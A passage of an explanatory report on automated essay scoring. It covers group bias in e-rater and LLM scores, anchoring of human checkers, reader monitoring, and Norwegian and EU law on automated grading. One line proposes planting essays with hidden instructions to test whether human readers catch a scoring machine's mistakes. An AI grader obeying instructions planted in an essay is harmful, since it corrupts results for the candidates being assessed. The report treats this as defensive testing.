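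Bridgeman and colleagues doubted that the Chinese language explained why e-rater overscored candidates from mainland China, because it did not overscore candidates in Taiwan, who share the language. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching candidates to memorise long passages of correct but generic English. Human readers mark such passages down as off topic, but e-rater could not. The gap was smaller on the argument task, where memorised text is harder to fit in, which supports this explanation. The TOEFL results fit it less well, because in 2012 e-rater overscored essays from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as mainland China, according to the Hechinger Report.

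ETS also had five experts rescore 403 GRE essays on which e-rater and the human reader had disagreed most. Candidates in China wrote longer essays than average, with more sophisticated vocabulary but more language errors. The researchers concluded that e-rater was too lenient on errors, gave too much weight to length and sometimes undervalued content.

The full report, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018), adds that people seem to score by conditional rules, while e-rater sums weighted features. For example, a person might decide that an essay whose errors obscure its meaning cannot earn more than a 3. E-rater might subtract 0.6 for the same errors and add 1.0 for length. The researchers asked whether e-rater, the human readers or both were at fault for the score differences, rather than assuming that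 the human scores were right.

These gaps led ETS to start with the check design on the GRE instead of averaging. It chose a threshold of half a point because no group then exceeded the limit. However, ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human reading at that threshold.

Using e-rater only to check a human score was also slightly less accurate than averaging the two. In a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, ETS used different scoring methods on one sitting to predict the all-human score on the other. The prediction was within half a point for 77.7% of candidates using the average of one human and e-rater, 76.6% using two humans, and 75.5% using one human checked by e-rater. Averaging in e-rater's score was therefore the most accurate method for candidates as a whole, but it also let e-rater's group errors affect the results.

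### First language and LLM scores

LLMs also show gaps between language groups, though not always in the same direction as e-rater. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma 3 on 480 scored essays. The model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. Human readers had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band.

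Within each band assigned by human raters, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was largest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, and smallest among low ones, at 0.21. These gaps made a large difference to which band the model chose. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. It moved 52% of low-band essays by speakers of the European languages up at least one band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

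The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. The training essays don't explain this difference, since they included about as many by Korean speakers (56) as by Spanish speakers (52).

Gayed could not tell how much of the gap was bias, because the public data give only the bands. Within each band, European writers may cluster near the top and East Asian writers near the bottom. A rough estimate, based on each group's share of each band and assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve, is that European writers would average about 0.1 points higher within the medium band. Error in the human scores would raise the expected gap to about 0.17, through the false-gap effect described above. That is about half of the 0.33 Gayed found, so the model's scores may well also reflect something else, such as sentence patterns or errors typical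 of each group.

A 2025 study that Gayed cites is further evidence that the effect is real. In it, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 overscored German speakers more than Chinese, French or Spanish speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. E-rater overscored candidates from China, but Gayed's model scored Chinese speakers below the average for their band. An examination body that replaces its scoring engine therefore can't assume that the same groups will gain or lose.

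A model might also recognise a writer's background from the essay alone. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o guess the sex and first language of the writers of 5,592 American school essays, then score the essays in separate sessions. It guessed the writer's sex for only 8% of essays. It guessed whether the writer was a native speaker for almost all of them, and was right 82% of the time on average across six topics. Always guessing "native" would have been right more often, because 90% of the writers were native speakers. GPT-4o beat that rule only on the topic with the most non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule.

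GPT-4o's scores showed almost no bias by sex. Among students whose first language it had identified correctly, its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the other students, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. The non-native writers it recognised probably had the most unusual English, which may have made their essays harder to score, so the larger error doesn't prove that recognising them made GPT-4o less accurate. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly by sex or first language.

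### Ethnicity and the bunching of scores

In an ETS test described by The Hechinger Report, GPT-4o scored 13,121 American school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Its average score was 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters. It scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, and other groups about 0.9 points lower.

The extra loss may have little to do with ethnicity. Asian American students had the highest average score from human raters among the groups mentioned, 4.3, and LLMs tend to score strong essays too low. If GPT-4o's scores rose by only 0.7 for each point in the human score, a group 0.6 points above the average would lose an extra 0.18 points, which is nearly the whole difference. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* found that ChatGPT-4o never gave a 6 to any of about 24,000 such essays. Comparing students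 with the same human scores would show whether Asian American students lost more than students from other groups. But if a university uses the scores to select students, the group loses places whatever the cause.

Plasencia-Calaña compared GPT-4o-mini with several models trained on scored essays, using American school essays on 15 topics. The most accurate trained model, which used measured features of the text, agreed with people better than GPT-4o-mini on every topic. Its QWK ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, while GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.25 to 0.58 when given only instructions. Both models rarely gave the right score to very weak and very strong essays. Giving rare scores more weight in training helped the trained model somewhat, but Plasencia-Calaña found no effective remedy for GPT-4o-mini.

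The trained model and GPT-4o-mini were also both biased according to the equalized-odds measure. The largest disparities were on one essay topic, seeking several people's opinions. The trained model's disparity between white students and others on that topic reached 0.91 for essays scored 5, while GPT-4o-mini's highest was 0.28. For English learners, the figures were 0.75 and 0.40.

That topic is unusual because a program given only the students' demographic details could predict the scores human raters gave them with a QWK of 0.81. This shows that groups got very different scores. Plasencia-Calaña reads it as a sign of very high bias, but the groups may instead have written essays of different quality. On the other eight topics with published figures for sex, GPT-4o-mini usually had the larger disparity at scores of 1 to 4.

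GPT-4o-mini showed zero disparity between the sexes at a score of 6 on every topic. A model that never gives a 6 would get the same result, so zero disparity does not by itself show that a model is fair. The measure has to be read together with the model's accuracy at each score.

### Style, dialect and disability

Experiments that score several versions of the same essay avoid the problem of comparing different writers. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 essays in standard English, then made three other versions of each with the same content: one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open LLMs, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored the essays out of 10 with explicit instructions to ignore grammar and style.

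| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes made little difference to answers in mathematics and programming, where only one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant. Whether the lost points are unfair depends on the examination. An English test may reasonably penalise informal language, but a history paper that awards marks only for content should not. The experiment also did not test human readers, who might have taken off points under the same instructions, perhaps just as many.

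The evidence on dialect is less direct, because neither of the two studies described here had models score examination answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) examined reward models, which developers use to rate an LLM's replies during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream English, and often preferred the mainstream version. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six LLMs tested preferred to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English. These findings give reason to expect that automated scoring would penalize dialect, but they don't show how large the penalty would be.

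Disability has received less attention. *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students* (Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues, 2016) covered college students with and without learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but it predates LLMs. The essay collection that Plasencia-Calaña used records disability status, so researchers could repeat the comparison with current models. A machine that gives weight to spelling or length could plausibly score candidates with dyslexia too low on exams meant to test something else.

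### When only the stated identity changes

Some experiments keep the text the same and change only the prompt's description of the writer. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a third-grade essay that ChatGPT scored lower when the student was described as "Black" instead of "White". This is a single demonstration, and an LLM's scores can vary by chance. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a fuller experiment by Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same writing differently when the prompt gave a different race, social class or type of school. The review calls the bias subtle, and ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old.

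*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested whether scores change when only the name of the file changes. In a preliminary test, one model scored documents about 0.24 points lower when they were labelled as an LLM's work than when they were labelled as a person's. The experiment used only four documents and compared people with machines, so it does not show whether automated scoring treats different groups of people equally.

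Two studies of how LLMs review research papers contradict each other. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that LLMs favoured authors from prestigious institutions, while the effects of authors' sex were less consistent. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), one model gave papers an average score of 7.43 with the authors' names hidden, 7.44 with prestigious authors and 7.38 with less prestigious ones, and a second model's scores differed as little.

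An examination body can remove the candidate's name, school and other details from everything the model receives, including filenames, so it doesn't need to settle this disagreement. Clues about the candidate will still remain in the writing itself.

### Bias in human readers

ETS acknowledges that human readers' cognitive limits can also add systematic biases to scores, and that these can be difficult or impossible to measure. A reader who sees a name may guess the candidate's sex or ethnicity, and untidy handwriting may lower the score for a good argument. Software that receives anonymous, typed answers can't react to either. But if candidates write by hand, the transcription software may misread some people's handwriting more often than others'.

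Automated scoring also has less of an advantage over human readers than it seems, because an examining body can hide names from those readers and have candidates type. Even anonymous text carries information about the writer. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) studied a language model trained to score school essays. Both work for Cambium, the company that scores the Texas tests. According to Yang and colleagues, Kwako and Ormerod found traces of demographic differences in the model's internal calculations.

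Human bias also affects the measurements, since nearly all of them treat human scores as correct. Suppose readers score essays with features of a dialect half a point too low, and a developer trains a machine on those scores. The machine will learn the same penalty, and the SMD for speakers of that dialect will be close to zero. Conversely, a gap between machine and human scores could mean that the machine is fairer than the readers. The Learning Agency observes that human scores also differ by race, and that reader bias may not be the only cause.

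Outside evidence can help. ETS checks whether machine and human scores predict other measures, such as results on the rest of the GRE, equally well for each group. An exam body could also repeat the rewriting experiment with human readers, giving some the standard version of an answer and others the dialect version. If the readers penalise dialect where the marking guide doesn't, the body needs to retrain them before it uses their scores to train or judge a machine.

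### What a human second reader repairs

Suppose a machine overscores group A by 0.3 points and underscores group B by 0.2, while human readers favour neither. If the machine scores alone, a candidate from group A gets half a point more on average than an equally good candidate from group B. Averaging the machine's score with one human score halves both errors, to +0.15 and −0.10, so the gap falls to 0.25 points.

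A discrepancy threshold of one point adds little protection. If the difference between the machine's score and the human's has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 46 in every 1,000 essays would exceed the threshold with an unbiased machine. With this machine, 85 in every 1,000 essays from group A and 63 in every 1,000 from group B would exceed it. More than 90% of each group's essays would still go through without another reading, and staff who looked at individual discrepancies would see mostly ordinary disagreement.

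The table gives the average error that remains under different rules, assuming that the random errors of the human and the machine are independent and equally large, and that two human scores replace the machine's after a discrepancy.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | Gap between equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average of machine and human, no threshold | +0.15 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
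| Average, threshold of 1 point | +0.12 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Average, threshold of half a point | +0.06 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Check design, threshold of 1 point | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The check design almost removes the gap, because the machine's score never counts toward the result. A small gap remains because the machine's score still determines which essays get a second human reading. In group A, these are more often essays that the first person scored too low, so the second reading tends to raise the result. Halving the threshold also narrows the gap when the body averages the scores, but 40% of group A's essays and 36% of group B's would then need another reader. ETS expected similar rates with its half-point threshold.

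Even a gap of 0.25 can affect pass rates. If both groups are equally able, their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the pass mark is at the average, about 57% of group A and 45% of group B would pass. In a machine-first design, where people rescore a random 25% of essays, the average gap would be 0.38, and the other 75% of candidates would have no protection.

All of this assumes that the human readers are unbiased. If they also overscore group A by 0.3 points, averaging the human and machine scores leaves that error unchanged.

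Individual discrepancies reveal little, so the body has to look for bias in group averages. It could have two people score a random sample of essays without seeing the machine's scores, then compare the human and machine scores by group and by question. The body would hold the candidates' demographic details separately, so that no reader sees them. The sample has to be large for every group. With a correlation of 0.70 between machine and human scores, measuring one group's SMD to within 0.05 takes about 900 essays from that group. For small groups, the body may have to combine several sittings, which it can do only if the model stays the same.

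If the body finds a gap, adding 0.2 points to every score in group B would correct the average but not the individual errors. Candidates in the group whose writing the machine already scores accurately would gain points they hadn't earned. The adjustment would also make a candidate's result depend directly on group membership, which could be unlawful. A better remedy is to find out which features of the writing cause the error and retrain the machine. Meanwhile, the body can stop counting the machine's score and use it only as a check.

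## Whether the human reader really checks the machine

A human reader protects candidates from the machine's mistakes only by judging the essay independently. If the reader sees the machine's score and gives a score closer to it as a result, the two scores agree more often and fewer essays go to a further reader. The examination body's agreement statistics then improve even though nobody has caught more mistakes.

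### Blind reading, assisted reading and approval

In blind reading, the human scores the essay without seeing the machine's score. In assisted reading, the human sees the machine's score before deciding on a score. In approval, the human only accepts or changes the machine's score.

Suppose an essay deserves a 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and a reader working alone would give it that score, but the machine gives it a 3. Suppose also that the body uses the contributory design with a threshold of 1 point, and that a reader who sees the machine's score moves halfway towards it.

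| Arrangement | Human score | Gap | Second person reads? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind reading | 5 | 2 | Yes, and gives a 5 | 5 |
| Assisted reading | 4 | 1 | No | 3.5 |
| Approval without a careful reading | 3 | 0 | No | 3 |

In assisted reading, the machine's score makes up half of the average and indirectly accounts for half of the human's score, so the machine determines 75% of the result.

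Requiring a human reader to approve the machine's score can work if the reader studies the essay and corrects the score when it is wrong, for example by changing a 3 to a 5. However, an approval leaves the same record whether or not the reader studied the essay, so the examining body can't easily tell which approvals were careful.

Williamson compares having a person review every AI mark with having a person and the AI mark in parallel. Reviewing every mark risks anchoring and uncritical review and doesn't improve efficiency, though it would produce useful data for developing the software. Parallel marking avoids the anchoring but requires senior examiners confident enough to weigh a human mark against a machine's when the two conflict.

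### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to be drawn toward a number one has already seen. A colleague's mark can cause it as easily as a machine's, which is why New York's teachers record their scores on separate sheets. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when it is wrong. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests guarding against both by withholding the AI's decision until the end.

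To measure anchoring, researchers compare readers who see a score with readers who see none. To isolate automation bias, they show all readers the same score but tell some that it came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The largest grading experiment of this kind, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), tested whether the supposed source of a mark affects how teachers check it. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work wrongly marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an algorithm had. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

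When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. The difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. It rises to 0.30 points, or 22%, after Goulas and colleagues adjust for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county.

The label therefore mattered, but both groups left about half of a three-point error in place, even though they had almost been given the right answer. Goulas and colleagues report strong anchoring on the suggested mark. But they had no group that marked the work without seeing a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the 5. Some teachers might have given the work less than an 8 anyway.

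When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Teachers also left more of the error uncorrected than with harsh marks, ending 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark.

The two wrong marks resemble typical LLM errors, since both move a student towards the middle of the scale. The machine may therefore underrate a strong candidate's excellent work, and the human checker may be slow to correct it.

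Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that teachers rated the AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, yet deferred to it more when it was harsh (Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences from other teachers could be due to chance.

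Real marking differs from this task in ways that could change the result in either direction. An essay has no checklist, so its reader may lean more on a suggested score or think harder about it. The teachers also marked only one piece of work, for a €0.50 donation to charity, and could not learn how often the algorithm was wrong.

### Examiners, tutors and trainee teachers

The experiment closest to a real examination used experienced readers of GRE essays. *Scoring with the computer* (Attali, Lewis and Steier, 2013) found that when these readers could see the automated scores, their own scores became more reliable but also more similar to the automated ones.

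Part of that gain in reliability may be misleading. Suppose two human readers and a machine are equally accurate and make independent errors. If both readers move their scores halfway towards the machine's, the typical gap between their scores halves, but the typical error of their average drops by only 13%. Agreement between the readers therefore overstates how much the machine has helped. Any error the machine makes also shifts both readers' scores in the same direction.

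*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did include a condition without AI. It tested 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public on a related task, judging whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. Each person gave yes-or-no verdicts on 20 tutor responses per condition, and the AI's verdict was wrong on four of every 20. The table shows how often the trained tutors were right. The figures in the second column are derived from the other published results.

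| What tutors saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 75% | 48% | 70% |
| AI verdict | 79% | 34% | 70% |
| AI verdict with written reasoning | 85% | 25% | 73% |

When the tutors saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they were slightly more accurate overall, but the share of its mistakes that they caught fell by half. The explanation made them more likely to follow bad advice. Members of the public followed bad advice even more readily. Their error rate on the items that the AI got wrong rose from 54% without AI to 80% with its reasoning.

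The tutors also rejected much of the AI's correct advice. With the AI's help they were right 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Even without the AI's advice, tutors did no better than chance on the items that misled it. The tutors were mostly in their early twenties and made quick judgments on short texts, so these percentages may not apply to trained examiners reading essays.

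Asking people to score an essay before they see the machine's score might keep some of the benefit. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones scored 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw the AI's score, its confidence and its explanation, and could revise their own scores. The trainees' agreement with the official scores, measured by QWK, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.77, but this increase was not statistically significant. The AI alone reached about 0.73.

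The pilot had no group that reread without AI, so rereading may explain some of the improvement. It also did not test whether bad AI scores led people to change good scores of their own. An examination body that used this method could keep the first score as the independent reading and treat the revised score as separate information.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a similar order in a university course. Teaching assistants received an AI draft of the written feedback only after they had finished grading, so the AI could help with the comments without influencing the grade.

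Two other registered experiments include the comparison that the Greek study lacked. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real student scripts, with 1,000 working without AI, 1,000 using an ordinary chatbot and 1,000 using an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* describes an experiment comparing teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with an explanation, in which some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong.

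### Blind reading in both directions

The simplest safeguard is to hide the machine's score until the human has submitted one. This adds no work beyond the reading itself, and the discrepancy threshold then applies to two independent scores. The person who settles a discrepancy should also score the essay before seeing the earlier scores, or at least not know which came from the machine.

The machine should also score scripts without seeing earlier marks. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers gave LLM judges an answer with a randomly chosen earlier score that was always below the pass mark. They report that such scores compromise the judges' independence. An LLM that receives a scanned script with a teacher's mark in the margin is therefore not an independent second reader either.

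Hiding the machine's score from human readers prevents them from copying it but doesn't make them careful. A tired reader may give every essay a middling score, which will often be close to the machine's, so the examining body still has to check the readers.

### How the bar examiners monitor their readers

NCBE's plan for the new bar examination shows what such checking involves, although both readers are human (Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker, 2024). Readers receive a scoring guide with sample answers and notes explaining each score. Before scoring real answers to a question, a reader calibrates by scoring five to ten practice answers. The system then mixes "validity responses", each a clear example of one score level, into the reader's queue. These work like England's seeds.

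NCBE developed its monitoring of readers gradually. Light and Shoemaker (2025) report that the earliest tests used spreadsheets and a few validity responses, with no calibration, so drift was hard to detect. The later system alerts readers when their scores start to drift, and team leaders can follow each reader's accuracy during scoring. Settling disagreements between readers also serves as further training.

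Clear examples reveal drift well, but they don't test how a reader handles borderline or unusual answers. A body that wants its human readers to catch a machine's mistakes should also plant the kinds of answers machines misjudge, such as brilliant short essays, polished but empty ones, and essays containing hidden instructions.

Assisted reading and approval need a different kind of planted answer. If the machine scores 90% of the planted essays correctly, a reader who copies every score will also be right on 90% and may pass the check. The body would have to attach deliberately wrong machine scores to some planted essays and count how many the reader corrects. It could then stop and retrain a reader who approves wrong scores, as English boards do with examiners who fail on planted answers. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, those boards may also check an examiner's earlier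 marking.

### Sampling and the power to overrule

If people read only some of the essays, some of those should be chosen at random. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full marks and having people concentrate on the other answers. This saves time, but nobody would discover undeserved full marks, even if candidates had learned how to get them.

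If people review only the answers that the machine scored with low confidence, they will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. A random sample can include those mistakes. If a fault affects 100 of 100,000 answers, a random 5% sample will contain about five affected answers and has less than a 1% chance of containing none. Readers should not know why they have received an answer, because they may read more carefully when they know it is an audit.

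Readers also need the power to overrule the machine, and the time to do so. If changing a score requires a written justification while accepting it takes one click, a reader with a long queue has a reason to accept it. The body can watch for this by counting each reader's changes. If the machine is badly wrong on 5% of essays, a reader who has reviewed 400 should have changed about 20, and one who has changed none probably isn't checking. But since people also reject correct scores, as Chen's tutors did, each large change should go to another reader. Williamson likewise recommends a second marker when a reviewer disagrees with the AI.

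The machine also needs monitoring, and Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays at regular intervals to detect changes in the model. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts between model versions. Using 30 to 100 human-scored essays to set the initial scale corrected most of the error that such an adjustment can correct.

### What a real check costs

Having a person read every essay blind takes as many human readings as using one human reader and no machine. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and comments on each in 200 words reads and writes a total of 85,000 words. Habibullah and colleagues estimate that grading one long written examination in a large university course takes hundreds of grader-hours.

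Showing readers the machine's score may not save much of this time. Chen's tutors took about 6.7 seconds per item without AI, 5.9 seconds with its verdict and 10.3 seconds with its reasoning, which gave them more to read. The experienced teachers in the Chinese pilot said AI made them faster, but they had already scored the essays once. Readers could save a lot of time only by reading the essays less thoroughly, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

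Examination bodies might instead find more readers. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) compared 97 GCSE English examiners with 81 trainee teachers and 181 undergraduates on parts of 199 scripts. The groups were equally accurate overall. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. Certain questions were harder for some groups to mark, so boards would have to assign questions carefully. Still, the shortage of examiners results partly from whom the boards choose to recruit.

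### What people stop learning

If machines do most of the marking, fewer people will practise it. Williamson warns that this could reduce expertise across the education system. Many examiners are working teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. They see how students misunderstand a question and what separates a good answer from an adequate one. Professional development could replace some of this experience, but Williamson suspects that schools would give it lower priority than live marking and that its funding might not last.

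The loss would also affect the machines. People supply the scores used to train and audit them, and have to take over if they fail in the middle of a marking season. When strict instructions made several models' scores useless, Habibullah and colleagues repaired five small models by training them further on about 3,900 human-graded answers. A machine trained on the judgements of one year's examiners would keep applying their standards even as the subject changed.

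No long-term study has yet measured such a decline, and Meadows and Billington's findings suggest that new people can learn to apply a mark scheme fairly quickly. Choosing the planted answers, settling the hardest disagreements and deciding when a mark scheme is wrong probably take longer to learn. An examination body could protect those skills by having a rotating group of teachers blind-mark a random share of answers each year, which would also provide the audit sample.

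Copeland adds that when an instructor barely engages with their work, students lose expert feedback, which is one of the things they came for. This applies more to coursework than to public examinations, where most candidates receive only a grade.

### The argument that a human reader adds noise

The opposite view is that people score less reliably than the machine. Light and colleagues list fatigue, distractions and tight timetables among the factors that can affect a reader's scores. Education Week (2025) describes a Missouri teacher who, after 17 papers, might skip a comment she would have written earlier or judge a piece more leniently. If a machine is more accurate than a person, requiring the person's score could make results worse.

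If the human's and the machine's errors are independent, averaging the two scores is more accurate than using the machine's score alone, as long as the human's error variance is less than three times the machine's.

The computer-vision examination comes close to that limit. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the published gaps between the scores imply an average error of about 1.85 points out of 35 for one grader and about 1.0 for the best LLM. Averaging the two scores would give an error of 1.05, slightly worse than using the LLM alone. Giving the grader 22% of the weight would reduce the error to about 0.87, so the grader's score adds useful information even though it is less accurate.

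That LLM's result was the best of 171 combinations of models and settings tried on the same examination, so the LLM would probably do worse on another one. On physics essays, the machines were less reliable than the human markers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that expert markers differed by 6.84 marks out of 100 on average, while the models' combined mark was about 13.4 marks from the human standard unless the models also received sample answers.

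Comparing individual errors also leaves out the system around each human reader. Williamson cites the philosopher Maclure, who argues that institutions such as courts are designed to counteract the biases and noise of individual judges. Examination boards do the same through training, planted answers and senior review. *The ethics of deploying large language models in high stakes automarking*, an article in Cambridge's journal Research Matters, similarly argues that human examiners in a well-run system have greater potential to be trustworthy than LLMs. That defence holds only where the system is well run, and does not cover a rushed, unmonitored reader who has the machine's score on the screen and none of these supports.

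Average error is also a poor measure of rare failures. The Massachusetts essay that received a zero from the machine and a six from an assistant superintendent would barely change an average, but an ordinary human reader would probably have noticed the mistake. An exam body with a very accurate machine could keep this protection without adding noise to every result by collecting a blind human score for each essay and using it only to detect large gaps. Most candidates would then receive the machine's score. In England, Ofqual would have to decide whether that made the machine the primary marker, even though a person had read every essay.

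## Who may decide a result: law, appeals and responsibility

Accuracy alone would not justify letting a machine decide a candidate's result. The law may specify who makes the decision, and candidates may have a right to be given reasons, to have their work reassessed and to have a person take responsibility for the outcome. Norway is a good test of these grounds for human involvement because its government-appointed committee on AI in higher education assumed that AI would assess student work as well as most teachers do.

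### Norway's examiner requirement

Norway's universities act requires examiners to do the grading. Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget, a committee chaired by the physicist Anders Malthe-Sørenssen, concluded in its preliminary note *Foreløpige vurderinger* (2025) that this rules out fully automated grading. Presumably software also can't count as one of the examiners where the act requires two.

The act adds safeguards, including external examiners, new examiners on appeal, and another assessment if the original grade and the appeal grade are far apart. These safeguards exist partly because human examiners disagree, which the committee considers unavoidable.

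Without the examiner requirement, Norway's general administrative law would let software grade multiple-choice questions. It might also let software grade essays if the system were capable enough to make that defensible. But the justice ministry says public bodies can't use a technology for any automated decision it can't adequately explain, unless a rule makes an exception. So even if Parliament repealed the examiner requirement, it could still be unlawful to use an accurate system whose grades can't be adequately explained.

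Under the present act, examiners may use AI as an aid, as long as the human assessment is real. The committee warned that the process must not become fully automated in practice, so a university needs sound routines for involving people. Examination answers are also personal data, so a university must keep control of them and assess the risks to students' privacy before it puts them into an AI system.

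Using the answers to train a system is harder to justify. Students own the copyright in most written answers, and the committee thinks a university should train on them only with permission. But consent is a poor basis under data protection law, because a student may withdraw it and the university may be unable to remove that student's essay from a trained model. The committee concluded that training would need a general legal basis in national law. This conclusion matters for any automated reader that learns from scored answers, including the feature-based engines.

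### From trials to a proposed ban

In December 2025 the committee recommended that universities try AI both as an aid and as an automated grader. Whenever software graded alone, a human examiner's grade would be the official one. The committee also said it would consider proposing a change in the law to permit automated grading.

The final report, *Kunstig intelligens i høyere utdanning* (2026), published by Norway's education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) on 6 November, reversed that position. According to *Vil forby KI-sensur* (2026) in Forskerforum, a Norwegian magazine for researchers, the committee now considers AI grading indefensible on academic, ethical and legal grounds, even when it only supports an examiner. The committee recommends that universities write a ban into examiners' contracts, partly to stop the hidden use of AI. The ban is still a proposal, and the report is out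 for consultation.

When the committee changed its mind, its main objection was that people may be unable to verify how a system reached its assessment, which affects students' legal protection. It also cited two trials in which AI avoided the highest and lowest grades, and the risk that AI would undervalue unusual but strong answers. The reason was not that AI had turned out to be weaker than expected. In December the committee thought that systems able to grade as well as specialists were possible already or would be soon, and in November it said they were already possible in many cases and might reduce the need for two examiners.

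The legal case against automated grading follows directly from the examiner requirement. The case against AI assistance is less clear, since the committee had found eleven months earlier that the same act allowed it. The wider ban therefore seems to rest more on a judgement about risk than on the statute. The committee left open one long-term use of AI, which is to flag anomalies after an examiner has set the grade. This is close to the check design and to the use of AI that Ofqual favours.

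Two researchers at the University of Oslo, Stefan Schauber and Gunnar Rye Bergersen, told Forskerforum that the ban would come too late. Schauber believes that very many teachers already check student work with AI, and Bergersen asked whether anyone would regularly check examiners' computers to enforce the rule. Their evidence on current use is anecdotal, but a ban would be hard to enforce. An examiner who secretly pastes essays into a public chatbot leaves no record of how it influenced the grading and takes students' data out of the university's control. An approved system could log each use and withhold the AI's score until the examiner had submitted their own. A ban would protect students better than such a system only if examiners obeyed it.

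### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A result that determines whether someone graduates or may practise a profession would almost certainly qualify.

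The regulation allows exceptions to the prohibition when national law authorises the automated decision and provides suitable safeguards, when the person gives explicit consent, or when the decision is necessary for a contract. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to Malthe-Sørenssen-utvalget, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that these minimum safeguards also apply when national law authorises the decision.

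Article 22 therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will read every answer. A country could authorise machine-first scoring, as in Texas, and give each candidate the right to have a person reconsider the result. It probably couldn't let the examination body charge for this, as Texas does when a rescore leaves the result unchanged, because the regulation lets people exercise these rights free of charge in most cases.

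The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 is better known for its treatment of scores that one organisation produces and another uses. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. If only the lender's decision counted, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

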